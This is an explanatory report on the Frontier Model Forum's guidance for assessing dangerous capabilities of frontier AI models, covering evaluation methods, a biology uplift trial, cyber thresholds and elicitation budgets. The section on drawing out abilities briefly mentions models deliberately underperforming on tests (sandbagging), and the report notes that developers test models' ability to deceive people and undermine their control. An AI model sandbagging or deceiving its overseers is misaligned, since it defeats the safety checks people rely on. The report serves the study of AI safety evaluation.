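# The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on assessing frontier AI capabilities

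## What has the Forum published on capability assessment, and what is it for?

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organisation through which six large AI companies develop common practices for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Before releasing a model, a company needs to know whether the model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and there is no settled way to find out. The Forum has published guidance on this problem since July 2024. The main text is *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report of 22 April 2025 (the April 2025 report).

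Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, published on Google's blog as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised among other things to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, as the Forum reported at the time. These six firms were still the members in June 2026, when the executive director, Chris Meserole, listed them in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

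The Forum's member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Most of the board members listed in the report hold policy or governance posts at their companies. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, but it has a policy against lobbying.

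To join the Forum, a firm must have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires the firm to show that it has safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and to commit to at least three years of financial support. All members therefore have some kind of testing programme, and the Forum's guidance on testing draws on these firms.

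### From a threshold to a decision

Most of the Forum's vocabulary comes from safety frameworks, the published rules a developer sets itself for identifying and managing severe risks from its most advanced models. Leading developers began writing them in late 2023, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one. The Forum counted twelve published frameworks in April 2025. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, listed the same twelve companies that December in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

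The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, an ability specified in advance that would make a model too risky without added safeguards. The April 2025 report uses one example throughout, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Suppose a company has written that threshold into its framework and has just trained a new model.

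Its staff start, or should already have started, with threat modelling. They work with specialists to describe how someone with modest training who wants a weapon might acquire one, drawing on historical cases and on what they expect models to be able to do. They use these scenarios to decide what to test, then run evaluations, each of which is a single structured test of what the model can do in a given domain. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, many of them based on photographs and microscope images. The research group SecureBio developed it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages.

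A score on such a test does not settle whether the model has reached the threshold, because the score only measures how many questions the model got right, while the threshold describes an outcome in the world, such as a novice succeeding at making a weapon. Somebody has to analyze what the score implies about that outcome, with help from the specialists and from other evaluations. The evaluations and this analysis together make up a capability assessment. The April 2025 report describes assessments that compare the new model with an older one, look for a specific ability attackers now lack, or have people or models carry out a safe stand-in for much of an attack.

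If the assessment shows that the model falls short of the threshold, the company can treat the model's CBRN risk as low enough without new safeguards. If the model has reached the threshold, companies' frameworks differ in what they require. Some prescribe a set of safeguards or security measures, and others call for a second assessment, with safeguards in place, to decide whether release would be responsible.

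In the body of the report, the example requires the model to "significantly" help the novice, but the executive summary omits "significantly". Even a chemistry textbook helps a would-be poisoner a little, so nearly all the difficulty of setting the threshold is in deciding how much help is significant, and the Forum doesn't quantify it.

### What the earlier briefs settled

The Forum's work towards the April 2025 report goes back to *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a short brief it published on 31 July 2024 after interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms. The brief acknowledges how immature the measurement of AI safety was. Three pieces of its advice matter most for the Forum's later guidance.

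The Forum's guidance begins with domain expertise. An evaluation based on a mistaken understanding of the danger will measure the wrong thing, however carefully testers run it. For example, software engineers could write a very hard chemistry exam and learn little about weapons if what stops amateurs is handling the materials. The Forum therefore wants specialists involved from test design through revision. Where specialists disagree about a risk, it asks for a range of views and open discussion of test design choices.

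The brief also recommends testing both models and systems. A system is what customers use, usually the model (the trained network) with safeguards added. The two behave differently, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other. The Forum adds that testing the whole system is the most accurate way to judge a product's safety, since users seldom have access to the model alone. That is a fair point about a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it does not help much when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or a thief copies them, because the safeguards may not be included.

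The Forum also discusses marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do by other means. In its example, a user asks an AI system how to make explosives. A search engine may answer the question too, so the evaluation should measure how much dangerous information the system supplies beyond what a search would turn up. The Forum does not recommend this comparison for every risk. For harmful bias, it says the more useful question may be whether the system shows any at all.

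A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. A model that coaches a novice through laboratory work may add a great deal compared with web search and almost nothing compared with models already on sale. If every developer used the latest release as its baseline, each new model could look harmless while the total help available kept rising. The July 2024 brief leaves the choice of baseline to discussion among experts. Nearly a year later, the Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still described a "baselining challenge" as an open question.

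The Forum also recommends phrasing each task in several ways, since a model may respond differently to a question about an explosive device and a question about homemade fireworks. It recommends testing both ordinary use and deliberate abuse, because each reveals risks that the other misses.

In December 2024 the Forum published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which classifies evaluations by method and, separately, by objective. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials. Benchmarks are standardised tests, mostly automatic, whose scores testers can compare across models. In red-teaming, people, or sometimes other programs, play the attacker and look for weaknesses. In controlled trials, one group of human participants has access to the model and another does not.

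The objectives do more work in the later guidance:

- A maximal capability evaluation looks for the most a model can do before its safeguards go on. Testers usually run it once the model has learned to follow instructions, and they may use every available means, including further training and extra software. They should still have a particular attacker in mind, for instance someone who has stolen the weights but lacks the computing power or data to retrain the model much. An adversary with unlimited resources is the wrong yardstick.
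- A safeguard evaluation comes after the protections are in place. Some versions ask whether any trick of wording gets past them at all, and others ask about one domain, such as how well they withhold help with novel pathogens. Testers should repeat it when the protections or the training data change, or when the model gains a new tool.
- An uplift study measures how much better people do at a risky task with the model than without it. One group might have the model and another only web search, while both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups is an estimate of marginal risk.

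These distinctions matter when reading a company's test results. A model that refuses every question about anthrax does well in a safeguard evaluation, but that result doesn't show what the model could tell someone who got past the refusals. The April 2025 report is mainly about that underlying ability. Another brief, published in March 2025, covers which findings from biological evaluations developers should publish and which they should withhold.

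### How much the April 2025 report asks of anyone

The April 2025 report was the first in a series on putting safety frameworks into practice. Announcing the series, the Forum said that developers broadly agreed on what a framework should contain but varied a good deal in how they carried it out. It argued that more uniform practice would set clear expectations of what counts as adequate and let people compare different companies' assurances. It also hoped to support the development of standards.

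The report serves that purpose only modestly, and it is not binding. The Forum presents it as a "field-wide perspective" and a snapshot of current practice, and says that it does not describe any single organisation's methods. But the developers whose practices it refers to are primarily the Forum's own six members. They make up half of the twelve companies on METR's list, which itself includes no Chinese developers, so "field-wide" overstates the report's coverage.

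Most of the advice is permissive. Developers "may" err on the side of testing too many models. If a model overcomes every obstacle the experts have identified, developers "may" add precautionary safeguards or run further tests. Each of the five sections on methods, timing and organisation also allows developers to adapt the approach to their own circumstances. Most broadly, the Forum says that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid", but it does not appoint anyone to judge whether a link is rigorous.

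There is a reasonable case for not requiring a fixed list of tests, because tests go out of date quickly, as the Forum warned. It listed SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix real faults in software, among the benchmarks in common use. Fourteen months later, Meserole told Congress that leading models had scored roughly 60% on the verified version of SWE-bench at the start of 2025, and that Anthropic was now reporting 93% for its Mythos model. He added that many public cybersecurity benchmarks were close to the point where they could no longer distinguish between models.

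Two companies can both follow the report and run quite different assessments, so outsiders have little basis for comparing the results, even when both companies use the same terms. Any obligation a developer has to test comes from its own framework or from public rules. METR's December 2025 survey refers to two such texts, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53.

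### What it leaves out and what it draws on

The April 2025 report explicitly excludes testing whether new safeguards work, determining a model's alignment (roughly, whether its aims and conduct match what its developers intend), monitoring for harm after release, and conducting third-party assessments. The first two subjects partly overlap with capability assessment. The Forum notes that a realistic simulation of an attack can also help show whether proposed safeguards would be adequate, and that some developers assess a model's ability to deceive people and undermine their control. The ability to deceive is a capability, but whether a model is inclined to use it is a question of alignment, which the report does not address.

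The report also lacks detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to call for safeguards, a gap the Forum acknowledges only in the closing section. In the CBRN example, a company can learn from the report how to test a model but not what result should worry it.

The Forum later filled some of these gaps, according to the dates in its list of *Publications*. It published a report on risk taxonomy and thresholds on 18 June 2025. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which covers how developers put safeguards in place and assess them, followed on 30 June, and a report on third-party assessments followed on 4 August. In February 2026 the Forum added *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which extends the series to a single domain, and in July 2026 it added a brief on testing models in several languages. By the end of that month, it had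 listed no technical report on alignment or on monitoring after release. The closest publications were two issue briefs from 2026, one on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning and one on reporting and responding to incidents.

The April 2025 report is also a work of compilation, and the Forum names its sources. Besides the members' own frameworks they include:

- METR's guidelines for capability elicitation (the work of drawing out a model's full ability) and its safety framework for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier
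- *Early Lessons from Evaluating Frontier AI Systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models
- guidance from its American counterpart, then the US AI Safety Institute, on managing the misuse of models with both civilian and harmful uses
- *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper from Google
- a working paper from the research organisation RAND on testing models' biological knowledge
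- recommendations from a California working group on frontier AI policy.

So the guidance comes partly from outside the companies, and two of the listed bodies, METR and the UK institute, test models but don't develop them. But the Forum credits all of these sources together in one sentence near the end and doesn't say there which recommendations came from which source, or whether any of the outside bodies endorsed the result.

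## How do the three kinds of assessment support a conclusion about risk?

A developer can use any of the three kinds of assessment in the April 2025 report to conclude that a model's risk is low enough without new safeguards. Each kind requires a different inference, and each inference rests on assumptions that the test results can't confirm.

### Comparing the model with an older one

In a relative capability assessment, testers give the same tests to a new model and an older one whose safety the developer has already judged. If the developer judged the older model safe without safeguards and the new model scores consistently lower, it infers that the new model is safe without them too. If the developer made the older model safe with particular safeguards and the new model performs about as well, it can infer that the new model is safe with similar safeguards.

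The tests are mostly benchmarks. Some measure skills closely related to the risk, such as LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks. The Forum also recommends tests of general ability, like mathematical and scientific reasoning, because a model that is weak at these is usually weak at specialised work. This correlation is the method's main assumption, and it can fail if a model improves in one narrow area while its general scores barely change. The Forum therefore wants specialists to examine new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer, even in models with unremarkable scores. The method also assumes that the developer judged the older model correctly, and any mistake in that judgement carries over to every later model that the developer clears by comparison with it.

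If the new model outperforms every model already assessed, the developer has to consider how far it is from the capability threshold. The Forum accepts a modest improvement without deeper testing if the model is far below the threshold, because it would still be well short even if the measurement were far off. A small gain could matter a great deal when the model is near the threshold. Small gains can also add up, so developers may decide in advance how large an improvement, or how long a gap between assessments, will trigger a fuller one.

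The Forum concedes that benchmarks are often only indirectly connected to real harm, that people seldom check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and that developers run and score the same benchmark differently. It also asks for benchmarks with low saturation, meaning the best models don't already score near the maximum. Two of the benchmarks it gives as examples have since had problems.

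One example is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. OpenAI audited the verified version in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer usefully measured coding ability. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The other example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, has a reported score of 96% on the Diamond subset, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

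Ten days before the audit, the Forum published its February 2026 cyber report, which still listed SWE-bench Verified among the benchmarks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite. But the Forum also warned in the report about saturation and about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material.

Relative assessment is still useful for weaker models despite these faults. The Forum recommends it mainly for screening out models well below the frontier, and a model that scores 60% on GPQA is plainly behind one that scores 96%. Two models that both score 96%, however, could differ a lot in ability. Contamination is harder to handle because its effect depends on which model was trained on the answers. If the new model was, its score is too high and the developer may run unnecessary tests. If the older model was, the new one looks weaker by comparison than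 it is, and the developer may wrongly clear it.

### Looking for a missing ability

In a bottleneck assessment, specialists identify the steps where would-be attackers now get stuck, and testers check whether the model could get someone past them. If the model couldn't help with a step the attack depends on, the developer infers that attackers would remain stuck even if everyone had the model.

The Forum's examples include questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, tests of whether a model can evade detection during a cyberattack, and research engineering tasks scored against human experts. Testers need to know how people of various skill levels do on the same tasks so they can judge how difficult the tasks are.

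The inference fails if the specialists picked the wrong step or if an attacker can avoid that step. In the Forum's example, the step is thinking up new biological threats. A model that is poor at this might still help an attacker in other ways, since copying a known pathogen doesn't require an original idea. A model that fails with today's software tools may succeed with next year's. Testers also usually examine one model at a time, but an attacker could get ideas from one model and help carrying them out from another.

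These errors all make a model look safer than it is. The Forum admits that a test of narrow skills may instead overstate the danger, because it ignores obstacles outside the model, such as controls on materials. The result also depends on how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's abilities.

### Acting out the attack

In a threat simulation assessment, testers build a safe stand-in for a large part of an attack and measure how often people complete it with and without the model. Testers don't need to know in advance where attackers get stuck. For autonomous risks, they can instead have the model find and exploit flaws in test software without human guidance. The developer can conclude that risk is low enough if the model is ineffective in a realistic setting, or if the results imply a small increase in risk.

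This inference requires a proxy task that resembles the real one, participants who resemble real attackers, and enough participants that the study would probably detect an effect if there were one. The Forum accepts that testers often have to use proxies for legal and safety reasons. It also points out that a well-run study removes some of the problems an attacker would face, because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal.

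*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest public example in biology, a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks were modelled on reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used materials chosen for safety. Participants got safety training and high-level objectives but no protocols, and had to choose their own reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

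Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people in each group completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

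On the face of it, the models didn't help. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Suppose the models really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The standard error of the difference between the groups, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) ≈ 0.048.

The true difference of 0.066 is about 1.37 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, and the chance of getting one is only about 28%. The trial used a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement and requires about 1.64 standard errors, so the chance rises to roughly 39% by the same approximation. The exact test the researchers ran is stricter and would lower the chance somewhat. Hong and colleagues put it at about 36% for a doubling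 of the odds, a slightly smaller change that would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

So a trial of this size would miss a doubling more often than detect it. By the same arithmetic, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting one. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and 75 people per group would have been plenty for a gap that wide, but the tasks were much harder than expected. The Forum had warned of this problem ten months earlier, when it said that negative results may reflect the design of an experiment and that statistical noise can hide a real ability.

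Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the evidence across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It makes a very large effect of those models on a typical task unlikely, but it is consistent with anything from a somewhat lower chance of success to more than double the chance.

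The Forum helped pay for the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, sat on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The researchers thank staff from all six Forum members for help with design and operations. They also say funders had no authority over the trial's design or execution. The team registered its main measure in advance, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. These precautions make it hard for a funder to bias the main result.

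### Moving from one method to another

In principle, a developer starts with the method that takes the fewest resources and moves on if it can't show that the model's risk is acceptable. A relative assessment is usually enough for a model below the frontier. If it isn't, testers look for remaining bottlenecks. If they can't find any, they simulate the threat to estimate the risk and check whether the proposed safeguards would be adequate.

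The Forum presents this order as a conceptual framework and says that real assessments are often more flexible. Testers may run several kinds of evaluation at once or return to an earlier one. An early simulation can show whether a supposed bottleneck holds people back. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people with only the internet managed cell culture, although specialists had thought it would be hard to learn without a mentor. A developer who had assumed cell culture was the main obstacle would have built its bottleneck tests around the wrong skill. The boundary between bottleneck tests and simulations is blurry, since a test of one long laboratory procedure could reasonably count as either.

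Simulations also disrupt the order because they take so many people and resources. The Forum therefore suggests running them periodically to estimate the risk from AI models in general, then applying the findings to representative models. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the trial's organisers for GovAI, a research group on AI policy, recommends a new trial every six months, ideally. Applying an old trial to a new model is a relative assessment and has the same weakness. Whatever reassurance the Active Site trial gives can extend only to models no more capable than those of mid-2025.

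### How much ability is too much?

After testing, a developer still has to decide what level of performance would make the risk unacceptable. One option the Forum describes is to use expert performance as a benchmark. If a novice using the model performs key technical tasks well below the level of, say, a virologist with a doctorate, the developer can take that as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only as people approach expert level. That assumption may not hold for an attack that needs a competent technician more than a good scientist.

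Models have made this line less useful on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and brought them close to or above expert level on some benchmarks. Yet o3 was one of the models available in the Active Site trial, where nearly everyone failed to complete the core tasks. Matching experts on written questions is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck has gone, although scoring well below them is some evidence that it remains.

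Developers can also use results from simulations to decide what score on a cheaper test should worry them. Where developers have little direct evidence, the Forum suggests relying on specialists' judgement and adding a safety margin, though it doesn't say how large the margin should be.

The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief published three weeks after the April 2025 report, addresses more directly where to set the threshold. It reports that all six members have settled on roughly the same one for biology, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The brief lists five tasks that testers should check: devising or assessing ideas for threats, acquiring materials and equipment, designing weapons, releasing them, and carrying out biological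 research autonomously. It recommends judging by the accumulated evidence because one evaluation is unlikely to be enough, but says that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is sufficient.

The thresholds are worded similarly but differ in some large ways. In those listed in the brief, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research or tools. A fixed year keeps the baseline from drifting, but the Forum thinks it may become too rigid over time. Anthropic also assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, while participants in the Active Site trial had eight weeks. Even a much larger trial with the same design would therefore not directly test Anthropic's threshold.

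The brief doesn't quantify "significant" help either, and some members use "meaningful" or "material" in their thresholds instead. Forecasters could help put a number on it by estimating what a given result would mean for the world, an approach the Forum says researchers have begun to explore. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Someone would still have to decide how much extra likelihood is acceptable. The estimate is also shaky, given that experts and forecasters in a survey linked to the trial had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

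In the February 2026 cyber report, the Forum applies the same approach to hacking. It identifies two common thresholds: significantly helping people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and conducting attacks from start to finish without human help. The tasks to check include finding previously unknown flaws, writing complex malware and gaining wider control inside a system. The Forum acknowledges that exercises in which a model searches for a hidden "flag" give it a clearer goal than a real attacker would have, and that simulated networks often have nobody defending them. It also repeats, almost word for word, the biosafety brief's statement that "significant" has no agreed meaning, and adds that there is little agreement on what counts as a well-protected target. The Forum had still not settled when a capability becomes concerning enough, a question the April 2025 report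 left open.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

The Forum allows a developer to add precautionary safeguards or run further tests before determining whether a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI did both with Astra.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. The company tightened security, monitored the model for risky actions and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter controls.

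OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firm judgement on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the model was released on 3 September with stronger protections.

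This case was easier than the biology trial because one working attack is enough to show that a model can produce one, even though a failed attempt shows very little. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because its threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert-led work it describes covered a browser and an operating system. Given those two results, treating the model as Critical was the cautious reading. A developer with a mixed result like Active Site's would find it much harder to know whether precautions were needed.

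### Do the results carry over to the world?

Outside evaluators have doubts about this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that we can learn much from the results beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex. They were discussing tests of behaviour as well as capability. Behaviour is probably harder to predict, since a model that has built a working exploit in a test has that ability wherever it runs.

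But the Forum makes much the same concession about misuse by people. It says that getting from even the most realistic simulation to a figure for real-world risk is "fundamentally difficult" and that there is no agreed method. Researchers might multiply the measured uplift by the number of potential attackers and their chance of success in real conditions, but those last two quantities are mostly guesswork.

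It is also unclear whether the trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and split the process into separate tasks, which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image to them. More practised users might have got more help from the models. GovAI also leaves open the question of which way such trials err.

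Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit that researches AI systems, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence about safety, even though it is hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient. That seems true of capability assessments too. The Active Site trial is a better guide to what novices could do with the models of mid-2025 than any set of exam questions, but its results still weren't precise enough to reliably distinguish a doubling from no effect.

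## How hard should testers try to draw out a model's abilities?

A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. It may refuse because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. Testers may have given it a clumsy prompt, poor tools or too little computing power. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Any of these can produce the same low score as real inability, so a developer has to rule them out before clearing a model on the basis of a low score.

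The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A tester who capped each attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure even for models that could finish with more.

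### Matching the effort to the attacker

The Forum considers elicitation sufficient when it matches what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Testers should consider how much those adversaries would invest and which techniques they could access. A sophisticated group might remove a model's safety restrictions, while a less skilled one would rely on easily available tools and common ways around refusals. If the new model is only slightly better than the last, testers may be able to estimate from earlier assessments how much elicitation would add, but a larger improvement calls for new experiments.

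The Forum gives this advice for bottleneck assessments, but it applies to any test in which a low score would be reassuring. The Forum also advises testing the version of the model the company plans to launch, or one very similar. Some developers are exploring whether they can assess an earlier snapshot and then use automatic measurements to check that later training hasn't changed the model much. The Forum doesn't consider this reliable yet, so developers have to make conservative assumptions about how much the model's abilities might grow between the snapshot and the launch.

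Testers should also work closely with the post-training team, the staff who turn the raw network into a usable product, to learn what brings out the model's abilities. They should keep a version that refuses less, possibly with extra training in the ability of concern, because standard safety training hides abilities that even attackers with few resources can reach. METR (2026) reports in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of the model alongside the final one.

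When a model fails, testers need to find out why. A failure caused by a poor prompt or faulty tool is not evidence of safety, because those problems are easy to fix. Other weaknesses would stop most attackers but not all, and some are basic limits of the model. METR's (2024) example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities calls for someone to read the record of each run that did not get a full score, and for testers to check that success rates approach 100% as tasks get easier. In one hypothetical example, a model completes 70% of tasks lasting several minutes and 20% of tasks lasting about a month. METR would distrust that result, since a model capable of a month's work shouldn't fail so often at tasks that take minutes.

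Comparing results with known reference points can expose similar problems. The Forum notes that erratic results on similar tasks may point to a fault in the test. If the reference point is human performance, the comparison depends on how expert the people were, how much time and what incentives they had, and whether they could look things up.

The last practice is to leave a margin for better techniques, which often appear soon after a release, or to treat the assessment as valid for a limited time. The Forum doesn't suggest how large the margin should be or how long the assessment should stay valid. An expiry date is much more useful when the model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still add safeguards if a later assessment finds dangerous abilities.

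### A ceiling or a realistic attacker?

The Forum also calls this approach "maximal capability evaluations", but the maximum is what a particular attacker could reach, as in the Forum's December 2024 taxonomy. Testers worried about a lone amateur might stop after trying common prompts and tools, while testers worried about a state weapons programme would retrain the model and spend heavily on computing. Both teams could meet the standard and call their results maximal.

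Testers who put unlimited effort into drawing out a model's abilities would exaggerate the danger from people who can't match that effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes this point about safeguards, where too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. But a developer who chooses which attacker to assume can get a reassuring result by choosing a weak one, and outsiders won't notice if nobody writes the assumption down.

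Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that these assumptions are routinely unstated, inconsistent or poorly grounded. The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing an attacker by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
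- the time available.

Each attribute has several tiers, which Zhang draws from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Testers would commit to the profile before they begin, much as medical researchers do with an analysis plan before a trial.

Testers can easily turn several of these attributes into test settings. For example, the attacker's money limits the computing budget, and the attacker's technical skill determines whether testers should retrain the model. Zhang focuses mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and the developer can't withdraw. For these models, it seems prudent to plan for the most capable attacker likely to want the model over the following years.

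A written profile records which attacker the testers chose, but someone still has to justify the choice. The choice can also determine whether a developer reaches a clear conclusion. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The same evidence might have supported a firmer conclusion about a less capable attacker.

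Under METR's protocol, testers haven't done enough if another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. This test makes no reference to an attacker, and it is easier to check than the Forum's standard because a second team can simply try to improve the results. The protocol refers testers to separate elicitation guidance for the details, and the Forum lists METR's elicitation guidelines among its sources. To avoid tuning a model to the test tasks, testers improve its prompts, tools and training using practice tasks and then measure it on different ones.

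The protocol is also more specific about effort. If a developer's team can't draw out much greater abilities in a month, METR takes that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress may make the gains easy later. METR also notes that a developer could get a low score by not trying, since a model trained as a helpful assistant does badly by default at long, independent tasks. Somebody therefore has to verify the effort. Outside evaluators could do the elicitation themselves or check the developer's report for warning signs.

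METR's protocol recommends a computing budget worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a person for the task. In March 2024, METR defended this figure partly by arguing that models generally didn't make good use of much larger budgets. Newer models do make good use of them, so the figure is out of date.

### What a larger budget changes

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and on a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores hadn't levelled off at 100 million. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. An unskilled attacker with money could therefore buy some of the improvement that elicitation experts provide, so it is risky to assume that amateurs will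 only get a model's ordinary performance.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size required twice as much extra budget as the one before.

On a set of narrower hacking tasks, AISI estimated the length of the longest tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a developer comparing the two at a small budget may miss much of the newer model's advantage.

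McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect outside hacking. They tested six models on software, mathematics, medical and general expert questions, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit answers repeatedly. In one of the two conditions, they were also told whether each answer was right. Performance kept improving well beyond the usual budgets in advanced mathematics, on expert questions from many fields and on command-line tasks.

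In medical conversations, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI concludes that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. If that is right, a larger budget may add less when a model advises a novice in a laboratory, where feedback is slow, but these studies didn't test that. The test condition in which models learn whether their answers are right also matches some threats better than others. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while someone designing a pathogen may have no safe or quick way to find out whether it works.

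McFadyen and colleagues suggest testing across a wide range of computing budgets, to learn what well-resourced actors could do with a model and how people with fewer resources could misuse it. This removes part of the conflict between measuring a model's maximum ability and modelling a realistic attacker, since readers can look up the results for the budget that fits the attacker they have in mind. But this only works for computing, so testers still have to decide separately whether to retrain the model or give it expert help.

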